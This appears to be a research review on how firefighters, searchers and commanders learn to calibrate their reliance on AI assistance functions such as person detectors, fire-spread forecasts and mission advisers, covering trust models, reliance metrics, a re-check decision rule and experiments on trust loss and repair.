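# How Emergency Responders Learn When to Rely on AI Assistance Functions

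## What the assistance functions do and what calibrated reliance means

Fire brigades, rescue teams and emergency dispatch centres increasingly work with assistance functions, which automate part of a responder's task while a person stays in charge. Some steer a robot around rubble or pick out a person in a thermal image; others estimate where a fire will spread or propose a commander's next order. The operator is whoever uses or supervises the function, such as a drone pilot, searcher, dispatcher or commander, and must decide during the incident how far to depend on its output. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined this decision for decades, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and cars. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Robots support firefighters* reports that Germany's 1.3 million firefighters go out on about 3.9 million missions a year. Developers want robots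 to go ahead of the crews on uncertain missions and send back information.

Suppose a crew waits outside a smoke-filled house while a robot goes in first. From the doorway of a back bedroom, the robot scans the room with a thermal camera, and the commander's tablet marks the room as clear. A neighbour thinks the tenant was at home, and the commander has only one search team ready. If she accepts the mark, the team can go straight upstairs instead of first spending some minutes searching the bedroom by hand. But "clear" means only that the detector found no person in the images it received. The tablet would show the same mark if the tenant were lying behind the bed, and might also show it if soot covered the lens.

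### Control, detection, prediction and advice

Engineers often divide assistance into two kinds. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) separates perception assistance, such as maps and thermal images, from control assistance, which helps with the driving. A finer division is more useful for understanding reliance, because different people depend on different kinds of output, and errors in each kind have different consequences.

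Control functions move the robot. They keep it from hitting walls or tipping over, drive it to a waypoint the pilot has marked on a map, or work out how the gripper should grasp an object. The pilot relies on them and usually notices an error soon, because the robot bumps into something or stops. Such an error typically means losing the robot and leaving its task unfinished. A robot that tips over in a stairwell can no longer search for people, and it may also block the crew's way.

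A detection function marks something in the sensor data, such as a person, a flame or a leaking container. Searchers and the commander who allocates them rely on it. It can miss a victim, who is then left behind, or flag an empty room, which sends people into danger needlessly. Either error can look like a correct result on the screen. Lichtenfeld and colleagues expect detectors to do worse on burned or deformed objects, because the images developers train them on rarely include any. In *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with eight police officers from five departments in Virginia and identified a requirement for one such function, visual cueing, in which software highlights what a searcher should look at. The officers' departments did not yet have the robots under discussion, so the study records what the officers expect to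 want.

Prediction functions estimate what has not happened yet, such as where a fire will spread and how soon. For a missing person, Zhou and colleagues describe models that combine statistics on how far people of a given type travel with terrain and weather to map likely locations. Commanders and search planners rely on these estimates when they place people. A wrong estimate can keep searchers in the wrong district for hours or leave a crew above a fire that has moved faster than forecast. The harm appears late, when it is hard to trace to the forecast. Schrön, Heisel and Pfleging (2025), in *FAR*, propose an assistant for incident commanders that would first recognise the situation, then rank the risks and then suggest tactics. They point out that a wrong reading of the scene would carry over into the risk estimates. Their assistant is a concept, and they have not tested a prototype.

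Advice functions recommend an action, such as which unit to send to a call or what the commander should order next. The German Rescue Robotics Center in Dortmund, which fire services, universities and companies run together, has built one for commanders. *German Rescue Robotics Center (DRZ)* (Kruijff-Korbayová, Grafe and colleagues, 2021) describes software that transcribes the crew's radio traffic, interprets each message and writes a log of the mission. A second program compares the log with a reference model of how such missions should run, shows which steps come next and names the available people who can carry them out. In interim tests, the transcription had a word error rate of around 20%, and the interpretation was right about 80% of the time. The commander can't tell from the recommendation whether the software transcribed and interpreted the messages correctly. She can still catch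 a bad suggestion if it conflicts with something she knows, but it is much harder for her to notice a step that the program wrongly counts as done.

### From teleoperation to delegation

Any of these functions can have more or less autonomy. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) defines a robot's autonomy as the degree to which it can decide on its next action without human intervention. The lowest level is teleoperation, in which a person controls every function of the robot over a data link. A semi-autonomous robot handles some functions itself, often low-level ones such as avoiding obstacles, while the person makes the high-level decisions. At a higher level, a robot searches a bounded area by itself, then stops and alerts its operator when it finds something. In 2019, this level of autonomy existed only in experimental systems.

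Each of the Center's ground robots offers a full range of assistance, from direct teleoperation to fully autonomous behaviour, with several settings in between. The operator can switch between them at any moment, which the Center's engineers call sliding autonomy. At one of the lower settings, the pilot still steers, but software predicts from a height map how the robot will sit on the ground ahead, and markers in a 3D view show how stable it would be if the pilot carried out the steering command. At the next setting, the pilot sets a waypoint and the software plans the path, using the same stability estimate to penalize risky routes. For rough obstacles, a planner computes the movement of every joint in advance, including the flipper tracks, which it presses to the ground for grip. At the highest setting, the robot explores by itself. The Center's drone can work in a similar way. In tests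 without satellite positioning, the operator only set a target beyond line of sight, and the drone found its own way there.

Each increase in autonomy changes what the operator has to judge. With the stability markers, the pilot compares a hint with the camera picture and can overrule it before the robot moves. With a waypoint he judges a plan, and with exploration he judges a result, after the robot has made many small choices that he did not see. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a comparison across 16 search missions, nearly all of the higher-risk safety events happened in the fully autonomous runs, where operators could not intervene. One operator said that the robots might have entered dangerous areas without the operators knowing from where they sat.

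Most real missions stay near the bottom of the range. Daun and von Stryk (2023), in *Requirements and challenges for autonomy and assistance functions for ground rescue robots*, note that responders typically teleoperate rescue robots in actual disasters, sometimes because they have no choice. At a chemical plant, for example, a weak radio link and corrosive air kept the Center's well-equipped partners from using their assistance functions. But Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues call teleoperation exhausting and error-prone, so a pilot who refuses a good function out of caution risks making those errors instead.

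### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual terms come from a review of research on automation in general. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The commander outside the house faces both, because she does not know whether the bedroom is empty and somebody may die if the mark is wrong. Reliance is an action. If she sends the team upstairs, she has relied on the detector, whether or not she trusts it.

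Lee and See use a model from social psychology to distinguish an operator's attitude from the operator's behaviour. Beliefs about the function shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit, which they often do not. A pilot may trust the waypoint function but still drive by hand because setting it up takes longer than the drive. Conversely, an overloaded searcher may rely on a detector that he distrusts because nobody else is free to watch the screen. A questionnaire on trust therefore cannot replace a record of what operators did.

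In their account, trust draws on three kinds of information. Performance is the function's record, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for. A person detector with an excellent record of finding hikers in open country has earned trust on performance, but using it in a burning house is outside its purpose, and its record is little guide to how well it will work there.

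Calibration is the match between trust, or reliance, and what the function can do. Lee and See plot trust against capability and draw calibration as a diagonal line. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. Because trust can be right on average but wrong in particular conditions, they add a second measure, resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 people in clear air and 45 of 100 in dense smoke, and a crew meets both conditions equally often. An operator who always expects 70 is right on average but trusts the detector too little in clear air and too much in smoke, where overtrust can be fatal.

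Their last term, specificity, describes what the trust attaches to. An operator whose trust has high functional specificity judges each of the robot's functions separately, and might trust its driving but doubt its person detector. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as conditions change, for example dropping when smoke thickens halfway through a search. This may be the most demanding part of the scheme for responders, because they have to make a fresh judgement several times within one incident.

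Emergency responders can over-rely on an assistance function by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. These errors correspond to what Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 analysis of how people use automation, call misuse and disuse. Misuse means relying on automation so much that people stop monitoring or make biased decisions, and disuse means neglecting it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on human performance. An example would be a service that bought a detector and then withdrew the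 second observer from the screen without asking whether one person could still check the alerts.

A single bad outcome does not show bad calibration. An operator who follows a function that is right 99 times in 100 will eventually follow it into an error, but would do worse by ignoring it. Trusting people are also not necessarily careless. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. They call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

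### Alarms and silences

An operator can depend on a detector's alarm and on the absence of an alarm. The experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) indicated that people may trust the two differently, and Meyer built the distinction into a general analysis in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting on an alarm. Meyer calls relaxing while there is no alarm "reliance", which is narrower than the sense used above. To avoid confusion, this report calls it "reliance on silence", as when the commander skips the bedroom.

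Compliance should depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance on how often silences are right. These rates can differ widely. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 rooms, 20 of which hold a person. It finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 empty rooms. Fewer than one in six of its 116 alarms are correct, but only two of its 884 silences are wrong. A crew that responds to every alarm will usually find an empty room, and may well stop responding. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the event is.

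Suppose smoke cuts the number of people the detector finds from 18 to 10, while the false alarms stay the same. The detector now misses half of the people in the building, yet only 10 of its 892 silences are wrong, or about one in 89. Because victims are rare, even a broken detector that never raised an alarm would be correct for 98% of the rooms. An operator who judges silence by how often it is correct will therefore hardly notice the difference between a good detector and a useless one. She needs to know what share of the people present the detector finds in smoke like this.

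### What is different about an emergency

Drivers can learn such things through use. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes an on-road study in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead, on ten drives within two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Many responders will not use a search robot on ten real incidents in two months, and no two incidents are alike. Drills make up part of the gap, but Walker and colleagues argue that experience should be measured by the range of situations a person has met, not by time or distance. By that measure, a crew that has practised fifty times in the same clean, well-lit hall has experience of only one situation. Users also forget the limits of a system if they never encounter them.

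Smoke and darkness degrade both the robot's cameras and the operator's own view, so the operator cannot check a function by looking when it most needs checking. A driver who doubts the cruise control, by contrast, can see the car in front. Time is also short. Verifying an output takes time away from the search, and Zhou and colleagues describe commanders who settle for a workable plan in time over a better one that comes too late.

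Responders may learn little from an incident about how reliable the assistance was. Much research on trust between people and robots deals with repair after a visible failure. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) argues that high-risk settings such as search and rescue strain trust even where no obvious failure has occurred. In many incidents, a failure would never become visible. Crews find out about false alarms within minutes because somebody goes to look. When the detector stays silent, nobody checks, so a miss may surface only hours later, during the clearing of the building, when the operator has gone home. Even a correct silence teaches little. If the tenant turns out to have been at work all day, the commander learns that the bedroom was empty, but not whether the detector would have found the tenant there.

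## How to measure whether reliance fits reliability

A fire service can test how well its crews rely on a detector by hiding dummies in a training building and sending the crews in to find them. Afterwards, it can ask the crews how much they trusted the detector, count how often they followed it, or compare each decision with the dummies' locations. Researchers use all three methods, and the results often disagree. For example, a crew may report the same trust in clear air and in smoke but follow the detector less in smoke. Neither result shows whether the crew followed the detector in the rooms where it was correct.

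### What questionnaires capture

A trust questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I can trust the automated detection system". It is easy to run and measures an attitude that logs don't record, but that attitude predicts behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation in that tendency.

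Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same face, first alone and then with a simulated face-recognition system. They told participants that the system was right 95% of the time. Participants rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves, and the researchers calculated the difference between the two ratings. People who trusted the system more than themselves tended to gain more from using it, though the correlation was moderate (0.32). Average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the system, still below 95%, so most people would have done better by accepting every answer the system gave.

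Trust helped these participants because the system was much more accurate than they were. If the aid had been right only half the time, the performance of the most trusting people would presumably have suffered the most. A fire service therefore can't judge whether a high trust score is good unless someone has also measured the detector's accuracy in the conditions at hand.

Some researchers ask people directly whether their trust is well calibrated. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) asked 342 AI users in South Korea to choose one system they had used and rate whether their trust matched its performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. Those who trusted their system more also felt better calibrated, and those who felt better calibrated reported relying on it more. But Rehman did not record which kinds of system people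 chose or measure how well they worked, so the answers cannot show whether anyone's trust was actually calibrated. Rehman points out that people who trust a system too much may simply feel sure of their trust.

Suppose two searchers trust their detectors equally and both fully agree that this trust matches the detector's performance. One detector finds 90% of the people present and the other finds 50%, so at most one searcher can be right, but the questionnaire gives both the same score. Surveying more searchers would not help, because the questionnaire does not measure the detector's performance. People also judge their own ability poorly, which is the other half of the comparison. After the unaided round, Carragher and colleagues' participants guessed on average that they had got 64% of the faces right, when the true figure was 82%.

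### Counting agreement and switches

Software can log what people do without asking them anything. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions that match the system's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, used a switch fraction, which they call dependence, alongside a trust rating. They recruited 139 people online and analysed data from 80, after excluding those whose unaided answers were little better than guesses. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or orange squares, a hard task because the ratio was 51 to 49. They then saw an automated aid's answer and could change their own. For half of the participants,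 the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 images, and for the other half it fell from 100% to 50%. All participants rated their trust in the aid every ten images.

Dependence tended to follow reliability, with people switching to the aid's answer more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse. These two trends differed significantly from each other, but neither was significant by itself. Both were also shallow, at 2 to 3 percentage points a block while reliability changed by 10. Stated trust did not differ between the groups or change detectably from block to block, so from the questionnaire alone the researchers would have concluded that people did not respond to the aid's reliability at all.

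The participants may have sensed how good the aid was without being able to report it, but the switch fraction could also rise because more of their disagreements with the aid were their own errors. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. She is wrong in 30% of their disagreements when the aid is right half the time, and in all of them when the aid is always right. If people are less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, they will switch more often as the aid improves, even if they have learned nothing about it. Holland and colleagues counted all switches, whether correct or not, so their measure does not separate the two explanations.

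Counting how often a person follows advice can mislead even more. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who receives ten recommendations, seven of them correct, and follows seven. If she follows the seven correct ones and overrides the rest, all ten of her decisions are right. If she follows the three wrong ones and four of the correct ones, only four decisions are right. In both cases the log records that she followed 70% of the advice, the same as the share that was correct.

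### Scoring decisions against the truth

To find out which of these people they are dealing with, researchers need to know whether each piece of advice was correct. The simplest score of this kind is the appropriate reliance rate:

appropriate reliance rate = (correct advice followed + wrong advice rejected) ÷ all advice

When there are only two possible answers, such as "person" and "clear", anyone who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer, so the rate equals the share of final decisions that are correct.

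A single rate of appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at spotting the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI system's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants accepted most of the wrong advice either way, overriding it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

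Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have a more basic objection to scores of this kind. Somebody who follows correct advice may have reached the same answer already, in which case the advice changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise excludes cases in which the person and the system agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for one decision before the advice and another after it. They keep only the cases in which one of the two, the person or the system, was right at first, and compute two rates:

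- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the correct advice, out of all those in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct. The rest are under-reliance.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of all those in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. The rest are over-reliance.

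The choice of score matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. A searcher reviews 100 thermal images from a drill. She marks each one "person" or "clear", then sees the detector's answer and may change hers.

| Her first answer | Detector's answer | Images | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps her answer in all 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 12, keeps her answer in 8 |
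| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer in 7, switches in 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer in all 10 |

Her appropriate reliance rate is 79%, but she and the detector agreed from the start on 60 of those 79 images. She accepts 12 of the detector's 20 corrections, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. She keeps 7 of the 10 right answers that it contradicts, so her relative self-reliance is 70%.

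Many researchers would score her differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and about ten of them counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake alone. By that count, she over-relies on 13 of the 20 wrong answers, or 65%, and under-relies on only 8 of the 80 correct ones, or 10%. An instructor with these figures would teach her to doubt the detector more, but Schemmer and colleagues' rates would show that she already rejects a lot of advice that would have helped her. However, those rates leave out the ten images that she and the detector both got wrong. In a real search, a victim whom both have missed is still in the building, so the service should count those cases separately.

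In this example, the searcher would get 70 images right alone and gets 79 right with the detector, but the detector alone would get 80. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, a person improves on the system only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Here the searcher corrects 7 of the detector's errors but changes 8 of its correct answers to wrong ones. Carragher and colleagues' participants also did worse with the face-recognition system than the system did alone.

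Schemmer and colleagues tested their rates on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose reviews on which the AI system's advice was wrong half the time. When the system highlighted the words behind its advice, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant increase, while relative self-reliance stayed at around 70%. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so here too a questionnaire would not have shown the change.

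The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples accepted more of the corrections they needed than people who saw only which features had mattered. They also gave up more of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. A single score might have shown little change because the gain and the loss would have partly cancelled out.

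Schemmer and colleagues concede that asking for a first answer changes the task. People who have already worked on a case may over-rely less, or may cling to their first answer. Outside the laboratory, there is often no time to ask. A commander at a fire, for example, will not write down her guess about each bedroom before she looks at the tablet. A service could collect first answers in training with recorded images, or estimate them from other crews who worked through the same images without the detector. The second method resembles an alternative that Schemmer and colleagues suggest. Responders may also behave differently from the people in these experiments, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants.

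### When almost every image is empty

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, half the reviews were fake. But in a search, nearly all the images show nobody, and this imbalance distorts the appropriate reliance rate.

Suppose software cuts drone photographs of a search area into 1,000 tiles, 10 of which show a person. All the numbers here are invented. In clear air, a detector finds 90% of the people and wrongly flags 5% of the empty tiles. In smoke, it finds only 50% of the people and still wrongly flags 5% of the empty tiles. The fractions in the table are averages over many such searches.

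| | Clear air | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| People found | 9 | 5 |
| False alarms | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 9% |
| "Clear" tiles | 941.5 | 945.5 |
| "Clear" tiles that hide a person | 1 | 5 |
| Chance that a "clear" tile hides a person | 0.11% | 0.53% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known. Let p be the share of tiles with a person, d the share of people the detector finds, and f the share of empty tiles it flags. Then:

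chance of a person behind a "clear" = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In clear air this is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.9405), or about 0.11%.

A searcher who accepts every output has an appropriate reliance rate of 94.95% in clear air and 94.55% in smoke, although the number of people left behind rises from one to five. A searcher who treats all 1,000 tiles as empty, like the broken detector that never raised an alarm, scores 99% and finds nobody. The rate gives a missed person the same weight as a wasted look at an empty tile, so in a search it can rank the worst possible strategy above a useful one. A service should therefore report missed people and false alarms separately, or weight each error by the harm it does.

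### When to re-check a "clear"

Weighing the errors also tells the operator when to look again. Let m be the chance that a "clear" hides a person, r the chance that a re-check finds a person whom the detector missed, L the loss if nobody finds them, and C the cost of the re-check. If the operator moves on, the expected loss is m × L. If she re-checks, she pays C and may still miss the person, so the expected loss is C + m × (1 − r) × L. Re-checking is better when:

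m × r × L > C

L and C need a common unit, and in a search that can be time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second look at a tile takes 10 seconds and finds 80% of the people the detector missed. For each additional person found, the searcher would spend more than three hours re-checking tiles marked "clear" in clear air, and about 40 minutes in smoke. If she could find someone in an hour by searching elsewhere, L is worth an hour of her time. The expected benefit of a second look is then about 3 seconds in clear air and 15 seconds in smoke. Since each look takes 10 seconds, she should re-check in smoke and move on in clear air. To make that decision, she needs to know how much smoke degrades the detector.

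Other information can matter more than the smoke. Suppose the commander at the house where the neighbour thinks the tenant was home estimates a 50% chance that the tenant is in the back bedroom before the robot looks. If the detector performs as it does on the tiles, a "clear" lowers that chance to about 10% in clear air and 34% in smoke. Either figure is far higher than for an average tile in a large search area, and could easily justify a few minutes of searching by hand.

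The hardest number to estimate is probably r. Smoke that hides a person from the detector may also hide them from somebody looking at the same picture. If a second look in smoke finds only 10% of the people the detector missed, its expected benefit drops from 15 seconds to about 2, so it no longer justifies spending ten seconds. Sending somebody into the room would find far more of them, but C would then include the danger to the searcher. A second sensor, or a robot that drives round the bed, may offer a better balance of benefit and risk. L also changes if a crew is going to search the room by hand anyway, because a re-check then prevents only the harm that the delay would cause.

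A service can compare what its operators did in a drill with what the rule recommends. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly compares people's decisions with those of a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It distinguishes losses caused by relying too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart. An operator who re-checks too few tiles in every condition may be underestimating the harm of a miss. One who re-checks the right number overall, but as often in clear air as in smoke, needs to learn where the detector fails.

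## How trust grows, breaks and recovers with use

A searcher is about to use a robot's person detector for the first time, and her instructor has told her that it works well. She will probably see it succeed a few times, and eventually it will miss somebody. Her trust is likely to rise, fall and recover, but it won't necessarily match the detector's ability any better than it did at the start.

### Before the first search

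At the briefing, the searcher can judge the equipment only by its look, her instructor's word and whatever she knows about the people who built it. Emergency teams often start with as little, because their members may never have worked together. Researchers call the provisional trust that lets such a team begin "swift trust". Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, 2024) studied it in Bristol with 22 people, including a firefighter and a police officer. Each participant worked with two small wheeled robots to check a floor of a former department store for gas leaks after an imaginary fire. Fifteen had no experience with robots, and the rest had little.

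In interviews afterwards, one participant dismissed the robots as toys, while another thought they looked like well-made Mars rovers. A third assumed the university would not have brought people in to work with a machine it expected to fail. These impressions had little to do with whether the robots could find a leak. First-hand observation could also mislead. One participant thought the blue robot moved at almost half the speed of the red one, although they had identical hardware and drove at about the same speed. Two experimenters were steering the robots by remote control, but no participant said they suspected this.

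### A running tally of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a simple model of what happens next. They represent trust as a Beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1 and gets its shape from two positive numbers, α and β. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

The two numbers work like a tally, with α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Both start above zero because people bring expectations. Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight to β. Failures generally weighed more than successes when Guo and Yang fitted the model to people's ratings, though the model does not require this.

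Suppose the searcher leaves the briefing with α = 8 and β = 2, a success has a weight of 1, and a failure has a weight of 3. These values are invented.

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the briefing | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After five successes | 13 | 2 | 0.87 |
| After one failure | 13 | 5 | 0.72 |
| After 20 more successes | 33 | 5 | 0.87 |

One failure more than cancels the five successes, and she needs 20 more to get back to where she was. In general, if trust stood at m before the failure, the number of successes that restores it is:

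(weight of a failure ÷ weight of a success) × m ÷ (1 − m)

By this formula, the searcher would need 19.5 successes to regain the earlier level of trust. Someone whose trust was 0.80 before the failure would need 12, and someone at 0.95 would need 57. Long experience makes the fall in trust after a failure smaller, but it does not reduce the number of successes needed to recover, because the formula does not include the size of the tally.

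The same formula shows where trust settles. A detector that is right 90% of the time produces nine successes for every failure. With these weights, nine successes make up for one failure only when trust is at 0.75. Above that level the failures take away more than the successes restore, and below it they take away less, so trust ends up at 0.75 and not at 0.90. Guo and Yang derive the general result, with r as the reliability:

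long-run trust = (r × weight of a success) ÷ [r × weight of a success + (1 − r) × weight of a failure]

An operator's trust settles at a function's true reliability only if she gives successes and failures equal weight. If she gives failures more weight, she will underestimate every imperfect function, however long she uses it. A missed victim does matter more than a correct "clear", but the rule for re-checking a room already includes the harm of a miss. If she also lowers her estimate of the detector's reliability because of that harm, she counts it twice.

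To test the model, Guo and Yang used ratings from an earlier experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images. Each task had its own display, and participants could see only one at a time, so they depended on automatic alerts, which were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict each person's trust, the model used the data from the other 38 people, the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. With a new rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

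The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", because their trust swung widely, and another "disbelievers", because their trust stayed low however well the drones performed. Four people reported very low trust almost throughout. An instructor may therefore find that a run of successes does not win over a sceptical crew member.

The model's most awkward assumption for emergency work is that the function's reliability never changes. If the searcher has seen 100 results in clear air, 90 of them right, the weights above put her trust at 0.75. If smoke then fills the building and five of the next ten results are wrong, her trust falls only to 0.69, whereas that of a colleague straight from the briefing would drop from 0.80 to 0.43. Experience has made her trust more stable, so it also reacts slowly when conditions change. She would do better to keep a separate tally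 for smoke, but the model does not provide for one.

### A wrong forecast in a rescue game

*The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams* (Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues, 2024) measured people's trust in a virtual agent before and after it made a single mistake. In a computer game, 80 participants had ten minutes to carry injured victims to safety with the help of the agent, called RescueBot. Heavy rain fell three times, and anyone caught outside lost ten points and could not move until it stopped. Before the first and third downpours, RescueBot correctly advised participants to take shelter. Before the second, it wrongly forecast light rain and advised them to carry on. After each downpour, RescueBot reported whether its advice had been right, and participants then rated their trust in it.

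The researchers also varied how closely people had to work with RescueBot, with 20 participants in each arrangement. The appropriate reliance rate in the table is cumulative, so the third figure covers all three pieces of advice. The last column gives the rank correlation (ρ) between trust and the accuracy of the advice so far, which was 100% after the first piece, 50% after the second and 67% after the third. A ρ of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that higher accuracy always went with higher trust.

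| How they worked | Trust after each downpour (1 to 5) | Appropriate reliance so far | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each could do every task alone | 3.91, 3.24, 3.69 | 65%, 53%, 62% | 0.42 |
| Each had separate tasks | 3.87, 3.31, 3.64 | 80%, 53%, 62% | 0.40 |
| Joint action was optional but faster | 4.19, 3.13, 3.53 | 65%, 45%, 58% | 0.60 |
| Every task needed joint action | 4.14, 3.01, 3.73 | 80%, 45%, 62% | 0.69 |

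Trust fell after the wrong forecast in all four arrangements and rose again after the next correct one. Where people did some or all tasks jointly with RescueBot, trust remained significantly below its initial level. In the other two arrangements, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. RescueBot had by then been wrong in one of three forecasts, so an incomplete recovery was arguably the better response. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that joint work helps people calibrate their trust.

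That conclusion needs some caution because the correlation measures whether trust rose and fell with accuracy, not whether trust was at the right level. Trust fell by more than one point in the teams with joint actions and by about 0.6 in the others, and larger swings tend to produce a higher correlation. Three forecasts are also too few to establish how reliable RescueBot was. After one correct forecast, its accuracy would be 100%, but that would not justify complete trust.

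Reliance did not differ significantly between the teams. The reliance rates are cumulative, but what people did each time can be worked out from them. Of the 80 participants, 58 took shelter before the first downpour, 60 followed the wrong advice to carry on, and 68 took shelter before the third. So more people followed RescueBot just after its error, when their trust was at its lowest, than at the start. They may have been playing safe, because someone who has just been caught in the rain has good reason to shelter whether or not they trust RescueBot. Similarly, a crew may obey a robot's gas alarm without trusting it much, because leaving is the safer choice.

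Most of the participants were probably students, since the researchers recruited them through personal contacts at the university and 69 were between 18 and 24. RescueBot apologised and explained its error to all of them, so the experiment cannot show whether the apology helped.

### When a robot does not come

Losing contact with a robot can also reduce an operator's trust, even if the robot gives no wrong answers. In the Bristol study, half of the participants lost contact with both robots for three minutes. Their tablet reported a possible communications problem, and whenever they called a robot, they were told it was unavailable. These participants sent the robots about 35 messages on average and took 8 minutes 28 seconds, compared with about 12 messages and 6 minutes 15 seconds in the other group. At the end, they trusted the robots significantly less than the other group.

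They still completed about as many joint inspections. Half of the inspection points needed both a person and a robot, so anyone who wanted to finish the job had to call a robot again once the link was back. Someone reading only a log of joint inspections would not have seen that their trust had dropped.

When Milivojevic and colleagues staged a loss of communication, participants explained the robots' silence differently. Some found the robots rude or selfish, while others supposed they had something more important to do. One person first suspected a signal problem, but after three or four failed calls began to doubt the robots' integrity, meaning whether they were working for the team. The lost link was not evidence of how well the robots could inspect a pipe. Similarly, if the searcher's radio link drops out and she then trusts the person detector less, she is blaming the wrong function.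 One participant drew a more careful lesson and was willing to return only to "half trust" after the link came back, having learned that a robot could cut out for a long time.

In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 participants played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes in which some fires needed both the player and a robot. Halfway through, the robot refused to help for 30 seconds because it was leading someone out of the building, but the player could not see this. Half of the players read only that the robot was busy, while the other half read that it had to help someone evacuate first.

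Just before the refusal, average trust was around 8 out of 10 in both groups. It then fell to 4.26 among players who got no explanation and 4.74 among those who got one, so the explanation did little to limit the initial drop. By the end of the game, however, trust had recovered to 7.89 with the explanation and only 6.21 without it.

A longer questionnaire before and after the game gave a less clear result. Scores started a little over 70 in both groups and fell by 5.79 points with the explanation and 6.35 without it. Only the fall without the explanation was statistically significant, but the two falls are so similar that they are not much evidence that the explanation helped. Players also had to use the robot for some fires, so the game could not show whether the explanation made anyone more willing to rely on it.

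### Apologies and explanations

Operators may lose trust for reasons other than poor performance. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025), a doctoral thesis on military teams, also considers machines that do a task in an unexpected way or put other goals ahead of the operator's. Webb and colleagues' robot put other goals ahead of its operator's. Missing a victim is a performance failure, and Kox tested whether an apology can repair trust after that kind of failure.

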